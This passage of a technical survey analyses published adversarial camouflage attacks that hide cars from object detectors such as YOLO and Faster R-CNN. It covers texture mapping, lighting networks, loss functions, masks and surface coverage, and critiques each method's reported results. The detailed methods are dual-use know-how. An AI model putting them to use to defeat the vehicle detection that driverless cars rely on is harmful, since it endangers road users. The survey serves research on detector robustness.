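| All three, without smoothness | 88.59% | 73.54% |
| All three, with smoothness | 87.67% | 72.11% |

The objectness term did worst, although objectness was the best target for the patch by Thys and colleagues. This may be partly because they tested on the detector they had attacked, while these figures measure transfer to other detectors. The metric also favours the class term, because Wang and colleagues count a false detection as a success, and a car labelled as something else seems to qualify. The box-overlap term gives the highest figure on YOLOv5 but a poor one on Faster R-CNN, so it seems to exploit something that the YOLO detectors share.

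In another test, Wang and colleagues varied only the starting colours, and the ASR on YOLOv5 ranged from 84.56% for the car's original paint to 89.9% for a texture of zeros. A difference between two methods in such tables therefore has to be well above five points before the method is the most likely cause.

### Fitting a pattern to a curved body

FCA stores its texture as a flat image, which a UV map places on the car, like the printable T-shirt pattern in the previous section. The left and right headlamp surrounds can therefore have unrelated colours. However, the texture fits only one mesh. On a car with a different map, parts of the texture meant for the door would appear on the roof.

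DTA returns to tiling, partly to escape this. Suryanto and colleagues optimise one square pattern and lay it over the picture of the car as if it were a sheet of patterned paper. The software shifts the sheet, scales it, and tilts it to match the camera's position. Written as matrices, with *η* for the pattern,

$$\eta_{\text{projected}}=M_{\text{rotate}}\,M_{\text{scale}}\,M_{\text{shift}}\,\eta$$

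The pattern repeats when it reaches the edge of the sheet, and an object mask then trims the sheet to the bodywork. No step uses the car's 3D shape, so the pattern would go on a van just as easily. But the flat sheet is tilted at a single angle, while the hood, side and sloping windscreen frame of a car seen from the front corner all face different ways. The pattern is therefore about right on the largest flat area and wrong elsewhere. Suryanto and colleagues add random errors to the camera position during training to make the pattern less sensitive to some of these mismatches.

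For the test, the simulator applies the finished pattern to the car's actual surface, where it follows the curves. Suryanto and colleagues later found that the attack was weaker there: DTA lowered YOLOv3's AP to 16.91 in its own approximate rendering but only to 41.95 in the full simulator.

ACTIVE's triplanar mapping keeps the repeated tile and takes the car's shape into account. It needs a depth image, which records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel and which the simulator can export. From the depth and the camera's position, the software calculates where each visible point lies in space. From neighbouring points, it calculates the surface normal, the direction in which the surface faces there. It then checks which of the three axes that direction is closest to and projects the tile along that axis. For a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*) with normal (*nₓ*, *n_y*, *n_z*)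 and a tile of side *s*, the colour is

$$c=\begin{cases}T(y \bmod s,\;z \bmod s) & \text{if } |n_x| \text{ is largest}\\ T(x \bmod s,\;z \bmod s) & \text{if } |n_y| \text{ is largest}\\ T(x \bmod s,\;y \bmod s) & \text{if } |n_z| \text{ is largest}\end{cases}$$

Suppose *x* runs along the car, *y* across it and *z* upwards, and the tile is half a metre wide. A point on the door faces sideways, so *n_y* is the largest component and the software ignores *y*. If the point is 1.3 m along and 0.7 m up, the remainders after dividing by 0.5 are 0.3 and 0.2, so the software reads the tile 0.3 m along and 0.2 m up. A point on the roof faces upwards, so the software uses *x* and *y* instead.

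Triplanar mapping still distorts the pattern on slanted surfaces. Projecting along an axis stretches the pattern by 1 divided by the surface normal's component on that axis. The largest of the three components is at least 1/√3, so the stretch is at most √3, or about 1.73, reached only where a surface faces all three axes equally. With DTA's single sheet, the stretch has no upper limit. Triplanar mapping also leaves a visible join wherever the nearest axis changes, such as along the curve between the roof and the side.

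Nothing in the formula is specific to one mesh, so Suryanto and colleagues could optimise one tile on five cars at once. They enlarged the tile to 64 × 64 pixels, sixteen times as many pixels as in DTA, but ACTIVE is still a tiled pattern.

### Putting the scene's light on the car

FCA's renderer lights the car with its own light source, so the pasted car lacks the tree shadows, reflections and haze in the background image. DTA adds such effects with a network that learns from the game engine how paint looks in a given scene.

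The network receives a picture of the car in a reference colour and produces maps the size of that picture. In the simplified version that Suryanto and colleagues use for ACTIVE, there are two maps, *A* and *B*, and the rendered car is

$$X=A\odot P+B$$

where *P* is the projected pattern and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. *A* carries the shading. It might be 0.9 on a sunlit door and 0.2 in the shadow below it, and it is near zero on glass, where no paint goes. *B* adds whatever doesn't depend on the paint, such as the windows and highlights. Both operations are differentiable, so the detector's error passes straight through to the pattern.

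To train the network, Suryanto and colleagues used the simulator to draw the same car in the same place in a series of flat colours. A flat colour looks the same however it is mapped onto the surface, so mapping errors can't affect what the network learns about light. The first version used 50 random colours. ACTIVE's version uses only nine, which are grey and eight extreme colours such as pure red, white and black. With 82% less data, it reproduced unseen colours almost as well. Its structural similarity to the true images was 0.985, compared with 0.986 for the first version, where identical images score 1. This makes sense if the true relation between paint and pixel is close to the simple formula above, since a few examples are enough to fit a straight line.

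### ACTIVE's loss over all classes

DTA minimises the highest "car" score in the image. That can succeed while the detector still draws a box in the right place and labels it a truck, and a driverless car would brake for a truck too. ACTIVE therefore lowers the score for every category. For each box *b*, with objectness *o_b* and score *c_{b,k}* for category *k*, Suryanto and colleagues take

$$s=\max_{b,\,k}\;o_b\,c_{b,k},\qquad L_{\text{stealth}}=-\log(1-s)$$

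counting only boxes whose IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. The logarithm concentrates the effort on confident detections: the loss is 2.30 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and just 0.11 at 0.1.

Under the IoU condition, the loss doesn't penalise a box that covers less than half of the car. AP@0.5 doesn't count such a box either, so the test doesn't show whether any remain. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback.

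The study's ablation uses YOLOv3 and removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. A car in ordinary paint scored 93.01 in this test. "Augmentation" here means randomly changing the size, position, brightness and contrast of the rendered picture before it is passed to the detector.

| Modules added | AP@0.5, DTA's loss | AP@0.5, stealth loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.48 | 60.13 |
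| Triplanar mapping | 48.21 | 43.70 |
| Augmentation | 48.43 | 38.85 |
| Both | 24.66 | 22.48 |

With the stealth loss, triplanar mapping alone, which handles the vehicle's geometry, lowers AP by 16.4 points. Augmentation alone, which randomly dims and resizes the picture, is simpler but lowers AP slightly more, by 21.3 points. Together they lower it by 37.7 points, almost exactly the sum, so they seem to solve separate problems.

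The change of loss contributes little by comparison, about two points in the full method. But this test doesn't measure the stealth loss's intended effect, because the table reports AP for cars, and a car labelled as a truck counts as a miss under either loss. Measuring how often any box remained on the vehicle would have tested the idea more fairly.

### Weather

In *RAUCA*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) returned to a UV map. They argue that, even with triplanar mapping, a repeated tile never falls on the car in exactly the same way during optimisation and testing, whereas a UV map gives each colour a fixed place on the surface. They keep the neural renderer that FCA used and correct its lighting with a network like DTA's. The network takes an image of a white car in the scene and produces two maps. The software multiplies the rendered car by one map and adds the other. Because the renderer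 already handles shape and texture, the network only has to learn the effects of light and atmosphere.

A distant car fills few pixels, so errors on it hardly affect an average over the whole image. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each image's error by the ratio of the image's area to the car's area, so that near and far cars count equally. This reduced the mean colour error on the most distant cars tested from 6.76 to 5.23.

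They then optimised the texture in 16 kinds of weather, combining four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. Their ablation separates the renderer from the weather:

| Images used for optimisation | FCA's renderer | RAUCA's renderer |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60 | 42 |
| Sixteen kinds | 64 | 30 |

These are AP@0.5 values on YOLOv3, where ordinary paint gives 70. Training with more varied weather made the texture slightly worse with the old renderer and much better with the new one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the old renderer pastes a crisp, evenly lit car into a foggy street, so adding fog to the training images only makes them less realistic. Averaging over more conditions, as in the shared objective from the first section, therefore helps only if the renderer can reproduce those conditions on the object.

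On the same detector, the published ACTIVE texture scored 43.9 and the full RAUCA method 30.4. In 16 kinds of weather that neither had trained on, they scored 59.4 and 36.9. Nearly all of RAUCA's lead on YOLOv3 seems to come from training in fog and low sun, which ACTIVE's texture never had, rather than from using a UV map instead of a tile. In the ablation, RAUCA's UV-mapped texture scored 42 when trained in one kind of weather, hardly better than ACTIVE's tile. This evidence doesn't settle whether a free texture beats a good tile under equal training. The two methods also use different losses, so even the near-tie is only a rough guide.

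Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, object to correcting the light after rendering, because by then the car is a flat picture that has lost the information about which parts shade or reflect others. They instead place the light sources inside the 3D renderer and vary the light's intensity and the paint's reflectivity. Their objection is sound for reflections, which depend on the material, but weaker for shadows, because the reference picture that RAUCA's network receives already contains them. A practical advantage is that their approach needs only some background pictures rather than tens of thousands of images of cars.

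### Making the texture less conspicuous

A texture that hides a car from a detector may still be conspicuous to people. The simplest remedy is the smoothness term, but its effect on the attack is unclear. In FCA it reduced ASR by 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on the detector. In ACTIVE it strengthened the attack, lowering AP from 22.48 to 20.21. Zhou and colleagues tried three weights and got an AP on YOLOv3 of 34.3 with no smoothing, 30.4 with a little and 34.1 with more. All these changes are within the range that different starting colours produced in FCA. A little smoothing may help because a distant camera blurs fine speckle anyway, so removing the speckle does not weaken the attack.

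ACTIVE also has a loss term that pulls the texture's colours towards those of the surroundings. The software groups the pixels of the background images by colour and takes the most common groups, which in a town are likely to be greys and browns. For every pixel in the tile, the loss grows with the distance to the nearest of these colours. This term alone weakened the attack slightly, raising AP from 22.48 to 24.34. The term and smoothing together raised it to 28.22. Suryanto and colleagues compare the result to graffiti and concede that it is still abstract.

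Both terms only penalise particular faults, and a texture can be smooth and grey without looking like anything a person would paint on a car. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the search to images that a diffusion model can produce. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a numerical encoding of a text prompt. UV-Attack, the clothing method, optimised the starting noise, whereas CNCA changes the guidance. It appends an extra vector to the encoding of a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti" and adjusts that vector to lower the detector's score. Each update takes a lot of computation because the error has to travel back from the detector through the renderer and then through the diffusion model's 20 steps.

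CNCA keeps each number in the extra vector between −*τ* and *τ* so that the vector doesn't override the prompt. A smaller *τ* keeps the image closer to what the prompt alone would produce. An ordinary UV map scatters the car's panels over the flat image, which would break a coherent picture into fragments on the car. Lyu and colleagues therefore rearranged the map to place adjoining panels next to each other as far as possible.

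Lyu and colleagues tested whether people noticed the difference by asking 45 people, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, to rate pictures of the cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). The table lists these ratings with the average AP@0.5 over six detectors in the same study. DAS is the attack that covers only the roof, hood and doors.

| Texture | Mean naturalness rating | Mean AP@0.5 |
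|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 4.68 | 77.9 |
| CNCA | 2.84 | 49.5 |
| FCA | 2.11 | 65.0 |
| DAS | 2.05 | 72.3 |
| DTA | 1.86 | 54.1 |
| ACTIVE | 1.84 | 50.4 |

CNCA looks more natural than the other attacks and is about as strong as the best of them. Its naturalness rating is still below the middle of the scale, and closer to those of the other attacks than to that of ordinary paint. ACTIVE has the lowest rating despite its two terms for naturalness, which suggests that those terms capture little of what people mean by it. DAS leaves much of the car bare but looks no more natural than FCA. The survey asked people to judge pictures, and people who pass a car in traffic may judge it more or less leniently.

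The comparison omits RAUCA, even though the same four researchers wrote the RAUCA and CNCA papers, so the apparent lack of any loss from making the texture look natural may be misleading. The two methods can be compared indirectly through ACTIVE, because both papers tested its texture, using the same model of car and the same 16 kinds of weather. On the five detectors that appear in both papers, AP is on average 9.4 points lower with RAUCA's texture than with ACTIVE's, and 0.3 points lower with CNCA's. Restricting the texture to natural-looking images may therefore weaken the attack by about nine points of AP, compared with the strongest unrestricted texture. This estimate is indirect, and the papers used separate sets of test images and somewhat different renderers, but it is probably more accurate than assuming no loss.

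The choice of prompt has a smaller effect. On YOLOv3, three abstract prompts such as "colorful graffiti" averaged 49.1 AP, and three that describe objects or animals averaged 52.1. Most of that gap comes from the zebra stripes prompt, which gave 56.1.

Lyu and colleagues also varied *τ* for a single prompt and had people rank the five resulting images, with a higher mean rank for a more natural image. (These are ranks within one set, so they can't be compared with the ratings above.)

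| Limit *τ* | AP@0.5 on YOLOv3 | Mean rank for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 44.9 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 48.1 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 52.0 | 1.71 |

A looser limit strengthens the attack only in the first step, from 0.1 to 0.5, although the paper describes these results as a trade-off between appearance and attack strength. Beyond 0.5, the images look worse and the attack weakens. A looser limit permits every image that a tighter one does, so the optimiser must have failed to find the best texture, as it did with the large clothing patches in the previous section. Within this range, keeping the search near natural images seems to have improved both the attack and its appearance. An attacker who dropped the restriction altogether would have ended up with a texture that was uglier and easier to detect.

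## What masks does full coverage need?

Most of the methods above attack a car detector by drawing a textured car and putting it into a picture of a street. This requires two masks. The *object mask* marks which pixels of the picture belong to the car and is different for every picture. The *paint mask* belongs to the car's surface, stays the same from every viewpoint, and marks which parts of the car may change colour. The windscreen, for example, must stay clear so that the driver can see.

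FCA needs both an object mask and a paint mask. The object mask covers the whole vehicle, so the renderer has to draw the glass, tyres and lights too, and the paint mask keeps the texture off them. Without the paint mask, the texture would rely partly on covering the windows, and it would probably do better in a digital test than on a real painted car.

A paint mask can also be graded. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, introduced DAS, the attack that covers only the roof, hood and doors. (They are a different team from the one behind FCA.) Within those panels, DAS starts from an ordinary picture and tries to keep its shapes recognisable. An edge detector marks the picture's outlines in a map *E*, which is 1 on an outline and 0 elsewhere, and the loss includes

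$$L_e=\big\|(8E+1)\odot(T_{\text{adv}}-T_0)\big\|^2$$

where *T*₀ is the starting texture and *T*_adv the current one. The difference is multiplied by 9 on an outline and then squared, so changing a colour there costs 81 times as much as making the same change elsewhere. The optimiser may still repaint the outlines, but it has a strong reason to work between them.

Optimisation may never reach some points inside the paint mask. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, the extended version of RAUCA, found such gaps in the neural renderer that FCA and DAS use. The renderer reads the flat texture image at a limited number of positions in each triangle of the mesh. Points between those positions don't affect the rendered picture, so they keep their starting colours. FCA and DAS avoid the gaps by optimising the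 colours stored for each triangle, but then they have to stretch and reshape the result into a flat image, which can weaken the attack. Zhou and colleagues changed how the renderer reads the texture so that optimisation includes every point.

### One formula for patches and full textures

A patch attack on photographs does not need the object's outline. Thys and colleagues used the box around each person, which gives the position and size needed to place a square patch. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, note that most patch attacks fix the position in advance, for example at the centre of the object or in the corner of the image.

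A full-surface texture covers only the object, so it needs a mask that follows the object's outline. The bounding box around a car also contains road, sky and perhaps part of another car. A pattern that filled the box would cover these too and hide the car's shape. If the detector then found no car, that would be weak evidence that it would miss a painted car, whose outline stays visible.

Both cases nevertheless fit the formula that Wang and colleagues use in FCA:

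$$I_{\text{adv}}=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot I$$

- *I* is the original picture, with the unpainted car in it.
- *O* is a picture of the same size that contains the new appearance. In FCA, it is the textured car on a plain background, drawn from the same camera position.
- *m* is the object mask, which is 1 at every pixel of the car and 0 everywhere else.
- 1 − *m* is the reverse, so it is 1 on the background.
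- The dot means multiplication pixel by pixel, with the same mask value for red, green and blue.
- *I*_adv is the finished picture that goes to the detector.

The rendered pixel replaces the original where *m* is 1, and the original pixel stays where *m* is 0. To paste a patch instead, the attacker sets *m* to 1 inside a small rectangle and makes *O* a blank canvas with the patch drawn there.

The paint mask is applied one step earlier, and the same formula can describe it. If *p* is the paint mask and *T*₀ is now the car's factory colours, the texture that goes into the renderer is *p*·*T*_adv + (1 − *p*)·*T*₀.

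An attacker using a patch can choose its mask. Zhu and colleagues optimise the mask along with the colours, because they want patches small enough to evade a program that looks for patches. Deciding pixel by pixel what belongs to the patch would require a huge yes-or-no search, so they build the mask from a few rectangles with soft edges, where *m* falls gradually from 1 to 0. They can then backpropagate the detector's error to the rectangles' positions and sizes as well as to the colours. With a full-surface texture, the object and the camera determine the mask's outline, and the attacker has to find it.

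The mask also affects how the optimiser updates the texture. If the colour of *O* changes slightly at a pixel, the finished picture changes there by *m* times that amount. A pixel with *m* = 0 therefore contributes no gradient to the texture, even if the renderer drew part of the car there. If the mask wrongly cuts off a bumper, the detector receives the original bumper, and the optimiser doesn't train the colours of the rendered one.

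### Replacing pixels and adding them

Wang and colleagues introduced this formula as an improvement on DAS. They say DAS adds the rendered car's pixels to a picture that still contains the original car, which makes the optimisation slow to converge. The DAS paper uses "tensor addition" for a different step, in which the software paints the starting picture onto the car's 3D texture. The claim about adding pixels to the photograph therefore relies on FCA's description.

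Adding the rendered car to the original image would cause trouble. If the original door has a brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rendered door 0.5, replacement gives 0.5. Addition gives 1.1, which software normally clips to 1, so a small change to the texture doesn't change the picture. Even without clipping, the sum can't be darker than 0.6, so the optimiser can only brighten the door. The result would also depend on the colour of the original car. But FCA's ablations vary only the loss terms and the starting colours, so they don't show how much switching from addition to replacement contributed.

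Addition is harmless if the software removes the original car beforehand. Suryanto and colleagues do this in ACTIVE, as do Zhou and colleagues in the extended RAUCA. Both multiply the picture by a mask that blacks out the car, then add the rendered car to what remains. This gives the same picture as FCA's formula as long as the rendered car and the mask coincide. If the rendered car sticks out past the mask, the overlap becomes too bright, and if it falls short, a black gap appears. (Zhou and colleagues also define their mask the other way round, with 0 on the vehicle. Anyone who put it into FCA's formula unchanged would keep the old car and erase the street.)

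Zhu and colleagues also use addition, computing *I* + *m*·*t*, because their *t* is the change to each pixel rather than its new colour. Setting *t* to *O* − *I* gives FCA's formula, so the two can produce the same pictures. But *t* works only on the image for which the attacker computed it. A texture meant for paint has to specify the colour itself, since the same paint appears in front of many backgrounds.

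### Where the masks come from

FCA gets its masks from U2-Net, a neural network for segmentation (assigning pixels to objects or regions). U2-Net is designed to find the most prominent object in a picture, whatever it is. It suits images with one car in the middle, but a second car near the camera could presumably cause errors. The software then rounds the output to 0 or 1, so a pixel that is half car and half road counts as one or the other.

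Wang and colleagues estimated masks for simulator images because they reused the image collection from DAS instead of making their own. Teams that generate their own images can export the masks from the simulator, and CARLA has a built-in camera for this. For ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues export the picture, object mask and depth image from the same camera, so the three line up exactly.

Zhou and colleagues cite the difficulty of obtaining vehicle masks, along with labour costs and unpredictable weather, as reasons for working in simulation. Their original set has 40,960 images. If tracing each car by hand took one minute, the whole set would take more than 680 hours.

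For real photographs, an attacker can use masks from an existing dataset or have a network predict them. Existing datasets save the work of drawing masks but limit the choice of scenes. They also usually lack depth, camera position and a 3D model of the particular car, so an attacker who has the car's outline still can't render a new texture at the right angle.

### What a wrong mask does

If a car fills a rectangle of 40 × 20 pixels (800 in total) and the mask is one pixel too small on every side, the mask covers 38 × 18 = 684 pixels, and the remaining 116, or 14.5%, show the old paint. For a car of 200 × 100 pixels, the same error affects 596 of 20,000 pixels, or 3%. In general, an error one pixel deep affects about 2/*w* + 2/*h* of a rectangle *w* pixels wide and *h* high. A real car has a less regular outline, so its share would be somewhat larger.

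Cars this small are common in the training images. Zhou and colleagues take pictures from 5 to 20 m away, and a car 160 pixels long at 5 m is 40 pixels long at 20 m. RAUCA also uses the mask's pixel count to give small cars extra weight when training its renderer, and Lyu and colleagues use a similar weight in CNCA. In RAUCA, counting 684 pixels instead of 800 would give the picture 17% too much weight.

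If the mask is too large, FCA's formula would paste in the renderer's plain background around the car, leaving a pale or dark rim that no painted car has. The optimiser might then find colours that work only with that rim.

Shadows can cause this error. The shadow that the car casts on the road lies outside a correct mask, so it stays in the picture, and it still fits because the new car has the same shape. If a segmentation network labels this shadow as part of the car, compositing would replace it with blank background. Simple compositing also erases shadows that fall on the car, because they lie inside the mask, so later methods render the scene's light separately.

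The mask must also leave out objects that occlude the car, such as a lamp post. If the mask includes the post, the texture covers it and the car seems to stand in front of the post.

Wang and colleagues measured how well a finished FCA texture works when something hides part of the car. They tested YOLOv5 on 90 images for each combination of distance and hidden area. They report the results as attack success rates and give no unit for distance.

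| Share of the car body hidden | Distance 1.5 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 100% | 100% | 62.22% | 62.68% |
| 30% to 70% | 98% | 92.05% | 78.89% | 77.14% |
| 70% or more | 96% | 97.62% | 72.86% | 78.57% |

At close range, hiding most of the texture hardly weakens the attack. At the two longer distances, the attack surprisingly does worst when the least of the car is hidden, possibly because this ASR counts only cars that the detector found before the attack. If the detector barely recognises a mostly hidden car, the attack can easily make it miss that car. The table covers only images with correct occlusion, so it doesn't show what happens when the mask gets the occlusion wrong.

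The camera position can also be slightly off. Rendering a 40 × 20 pixel car one pixel too far to the right would leave a blank column of 20 pixels on its left edge and lose a column on its right. ACTIVE allows for some error by randomly shifting and resizing the tile on the car's surface during optimisation. This makes the pattern less dependent on its exact position, but it doesn't correct a faulty outline.

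The ablations of FCA and ACTIVE vary the losses, the mapping and similar choices but not the masks, so they don't directly measure how much these faults affect the final texture. Another FCA test gives some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues took a texture optimised in composited scenes and tested it on 4,320 images of the rendered car on a plain background, which involve no cutting out and so have no faulty edges. The ASR on YOLOv5 still ranged from 68.6% to 100%, depending on distance and direction. The texture evidently doesn't need flaws in the mask to work, though a better mask might have made it stronger.

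Mask errors can also make an attack look more successful than it is. A badly assembled image may not contain a recognizable car, and every metric would then count the missed detection as a successful attack. The remedy is to render a car in ordinary paint using the same mask and renderer, and to use the detector's results on those images as the baseline.

### Editing vehicles in real photographs

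The *In-the-Wild* method starts from a real photograph and a mask of the vehicle instead of a 3D model, and an image generator redraws the masked area. Fang and colleagues argue that textures rendered on a mesh depend on exact geometry, camera data and lighting, which researchers usually have only in a simulator. They use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and LINZ, a set of aerial images from New Zealand, both of which come with vehicle masks.

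The generator is Stable Diffusion, steered by an add-on network called ControlNet. ControlNet receives the vehicle's brightness values, which preserve its shape and shading, and a sample of the style it should take on. The *image-level* version of the method takes this sample from a strip of the photograph just outside the vehicle, which the software finds by enlarging the vehicle's mask and subtracting the original mask. The *scene-level* version uses something typical of that kind of scene, such as water for boats on a lake, so the vehicle would not need repainting each time it moved.

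Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to copy the style while keeping the vehicle's structure, without using a detector. In the second, the software places the redrawn vehicle back into the photograph with the same compositing formula as FCA, and the network learns to make the detector classify the vehicle as background. Another loss term keeps the colours close to those from the first stage.

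Fang and colleagues explain that this order prevents a misleading training signal. Early in training, the generator often fails to draw a vehicle in the right place. The detector's score is then low because there is no vehicle to find, and a network trained on everything at once would learn from that score as if its camouflage had worked.

The table gives AP@0.5 (0 to 100) on the detectors that the method was trained against. ViTDet is a detector built on a vision transformer. Diff-PGD is the stronger of two competing methods that also imitate a style. It was designed for classifiers, and Fang and colleagues adapted it to detectors.

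| Images and detector | Unedited | Diff-PGD, image-level | In-the-Wild, image-level | Diff-PGD, scene-level | In-the-Wild, scene-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 61.1 | 15.0 | 64.6 | 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 68.5 | 19.2 | 68.5 | 12.5 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 73.2 | 18.3 | 66.4 | 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 62.3 | 13.7 | 59.6 | 11.1 |

The "more than 38%" in the abstract is the method's smallest lead over a rival, measured in AP points. Compared with the unedited photographs, AP fell by about 69 to 87 points. The edits also reduced AP to between 11.4 and 40.0 on detectors that the method had not been trained against.

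Part of the effect comes from the vehicles' unusual appearance alone. After the first training stage, which involves no detector, AP had already fallen to between 65.1 and 73.6 on COCO and ranged from 52.9 to 92.4 on LINZ. Training against the detector accounts for most of the remaining drop.

These figures still don't show what a paint job could do, because the method uses the whole object mask as its paint mask, which lets the generator redraw windows and tyres as well as bodywork. The generator also changes more than colour. On COCO, the structural similarity between the edited and original pictures was about 0.84 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. Some of the difference is the intended change of style, but a generator can also blur a door line or soften an edge, which paint can't do to a real car.

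Mask errors could be a particular problem for the aerial images. One pixel in LINZ covers 12.5 cm, so a 4.5 × 1.8 m car is about 36 × 14 pixels. A one-pixel error all the way around its edge would affect about 19% of the car's area. If the mask were too small, the strip around it would include some of the car's paint, and the generator would copy that paint as if it were part of the surroundings.

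The more basic limitation is that the method edits each photograph separately. Two pictures of the same car from neighbouring angles may show different patterns on the same door, because training does not require the patterns to match. The method therefore does not produce a single texture to apply to the car. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint, and they describe modelling these as an advantage of 3D textures.

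They tested whether a scene-level edit still works in a new place by moving two edited vehicles for each type of scene into five new backgrounds each. Faster R-CNN's AP was 38.2 on the edited vehicles, compared with 99.5 on the unedited vehicles in the same places. But they cut out and moved each vehicle unchanged, so the camera angle on it stayed the same.

A small physical test by Fang and colleagues has the same gap. They projected 15 edited images onto 3D-printed models in a dark room and photographed them from close to the projector. They report a 100% success rate but counted a vehicle as detected only if the confidence exceeded 0.948 for LINZ or 0.806 for COCO. Some scores may have been as high as 0.55 or 0.71, and a system with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have reported vehicles with those scores.

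Projection still depends on a mask, because the edited region has to line up with the model. A painted car needs no mask, since the pattern ends at the edge of the bodywork and a lamp post in front of the car covers the pattern too. For FCA's physical test, Wang and colleagues stuck printed camouflage on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. Suryanto and colleagues wrapped a 1:10 model car in ACTIVE's texture and photographed it from all sides. Neither team had to cut anything out of the photographs before giving them to the detectors. Some digital tests also avoid masks. For example, the game engine draws ACTIVE's finished texture directly on the simulated car for evaluation. An attacker still needs object masks to compute a texture and to test it by pasting.

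## Does covering more of the surface cause more missed detections?

The simplest way to test whether coverage matters is to vary the paint mask, which sets the parts of the car an attack can change. A researcher could run the same attack twice, first changing only the roof, hood and doors and then the whole body, and count how often a detector misses the car each time. The loss, renderer, detector and camera views would have to stay the same. The researcher would also have to optimise the texture separately for each area, because a pattern computed for a small square can do very little when spread over a larger surface. Few papers run this test, and most instead compare their own full-surface texture with another team's patch, so the area, the loss and often the renderer change together.

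A fair test also needs a control, since any unfamiliar covering can make an object harder to recognise. Let *M*(*A*, *T*) be the share of objects that the detector misses when pattern *T* covers area *A*, let *M*₀ be the share it misses with ordinary paint, and let *N* be a random pattern. The effect of an optimised pattern *T_A* then splits into two parts:

$$M(A,T_A)-M_0=\big[M(A,N)-M_0\big]+\big[M(A,T_A)-M(A,N)\big]$$

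The first bracket is the effect of covering area *A* with anything, and the second is the additional effect of optimising the pattern. Both may grow with the area. A study that doesn't test the random pattern can measure only their sum.

### Some panels and the whole body

The FCA paper has the closest test on cars. The DAS attack colours only the roof, hood and doors, and Wang and colleagues also ran it over the full surface, calling this version DAS-full. The table gives P@0.5 in per cent on 3,000 simulator images, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

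| Texture | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 92.07 | 86.04 | 81.54 | 89.24 |
| CAMOU (whole car, tiled) | 74.01 | 69.64 | 73.81 | 76.44 |
| DAS (some panels) | 72.58 | 62.11 | 68.81 | 70.21 |
| DAS-full (whole car) | 60.52 | 51.43 | 49.93 | 52.07 |
| FCA (whole car) | 32.07 | 34.00 | 28.67 | 30.80 |

Extending DAS to the whole body lowered P@0.5 by 10.7 to 18.9 points, with an average of 14.9. With this many images, the random choice of pictures would rarely shift such a difference by more than two or three points. Different starting colours shifted FCA's attack success rate by five or six points on some detectors. Both effects are smaller than the drop from extending DAS, so the benefit of coverage is probably real.

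Replacing DAS-full with FCA, which covers the same area, lowered P@0.5 by a further 22.1 points on average. Changing the method therefore had a larger effect than changing the coverage. On YOLOv5 the gap was clear (28.5 points for method, 12.1 for coverage), but on SSD and Mask R-CNN it was only two or three points. Wang and colleagues attribute FCA's advantage to its loss function. FCA directly targets the detector's boxes and scores, whereas DAS is designed to scatter the model's attention, meaning the image regions that most affect its output. But DAS is also designed to keep the shapes in its starting picture recognisable, a requirement FCA doesn't have, so the loss function may not explain all of the difference.

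A more serious problem is that the two DAS rows come from different teams. Wang and colleagues copied the partial figures from the DAS paper, on the grounds that the test images and detectors were identical, but produced the full-surface figures with their own reimplementation. The 14.9 points therefore include the effect of any differences between the two teams' code and settings. The true benefit of coverage is larger if the reimplementation was weaker than the original, and smaller if it included improvements from FCA, such as the way of pasting the car into the picture. Rerunning the partial attack with the reimplementation would have settled this.

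CAMOU covers the whole car, yet in this table it does worse than DAS on all four detectors, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. Its search had no gradients from the simulator. A weakly optimised pattern on the whole car can evidently do worse than a better optimised one on a few panels. Universal Physical Camouflage, which uses several separate patches, did worst of all the attacks compared, with values from 74.58 to 82.41.

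### The toy-car photographs

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with printed textures on a toy car. They photographed each version from eight directions, at three distances and in three surroundings. That makes 72 combinations, so the 144 photographs presumably include two of each. The values are again P@0.5 in per cent. (The paper's text swaps FCA's figures for SSD and Faster R-CNN; those below follow its table.)

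| Detector | Ordinary paint | DAS (some panels) | DAS-full | CAMOU | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 | 100 | 94.44 | 72.22 | 65.28 |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.89 | 65.28 | 43.06 | 44.44 | 24.31 |
| SSD | 78.47 | 52.08 | 43.75 | 40.97 | 29.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 96.53 | 68.06 | 45.83 | 53.48 | 29.17 |

In the photographs, full coverage improved DAS by 14.6 points on average, almost exactly as much as in the simulator. The gains on individual detectors matched less closely. In the simulator, coverage helped most against SSD and least against Faster R-CNN, but in the photographs it added 22 points against Faster R-CNN and only 8 against SSD.

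Converted to counts, the percentages mean that YOLOv5 detected the partly covered car in all 144 photographs and the fully covered car in 136, a difference of eight. The difference is 12 photographs for SSD, which could well be chance, and 32 each for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. A difference of 32 is hard to explain by chance alone, but the errors are unlikely to be independent because every photograph shows the same toy car.

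Wang and colleagues conclude from the photographs that all the full-coverage textures beat the partial one, DAS. The photographs support this, since even CAMOU beat DAS on every detector, but in their simulator table DAS beat CAMOU. Each method covered the same area in both tests, so something else must have reversed the order. Possible causes include the printing, the choice of views, and the fact that the DAS team had produced the simulator figures for both methods.

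### Leaving the glass clear

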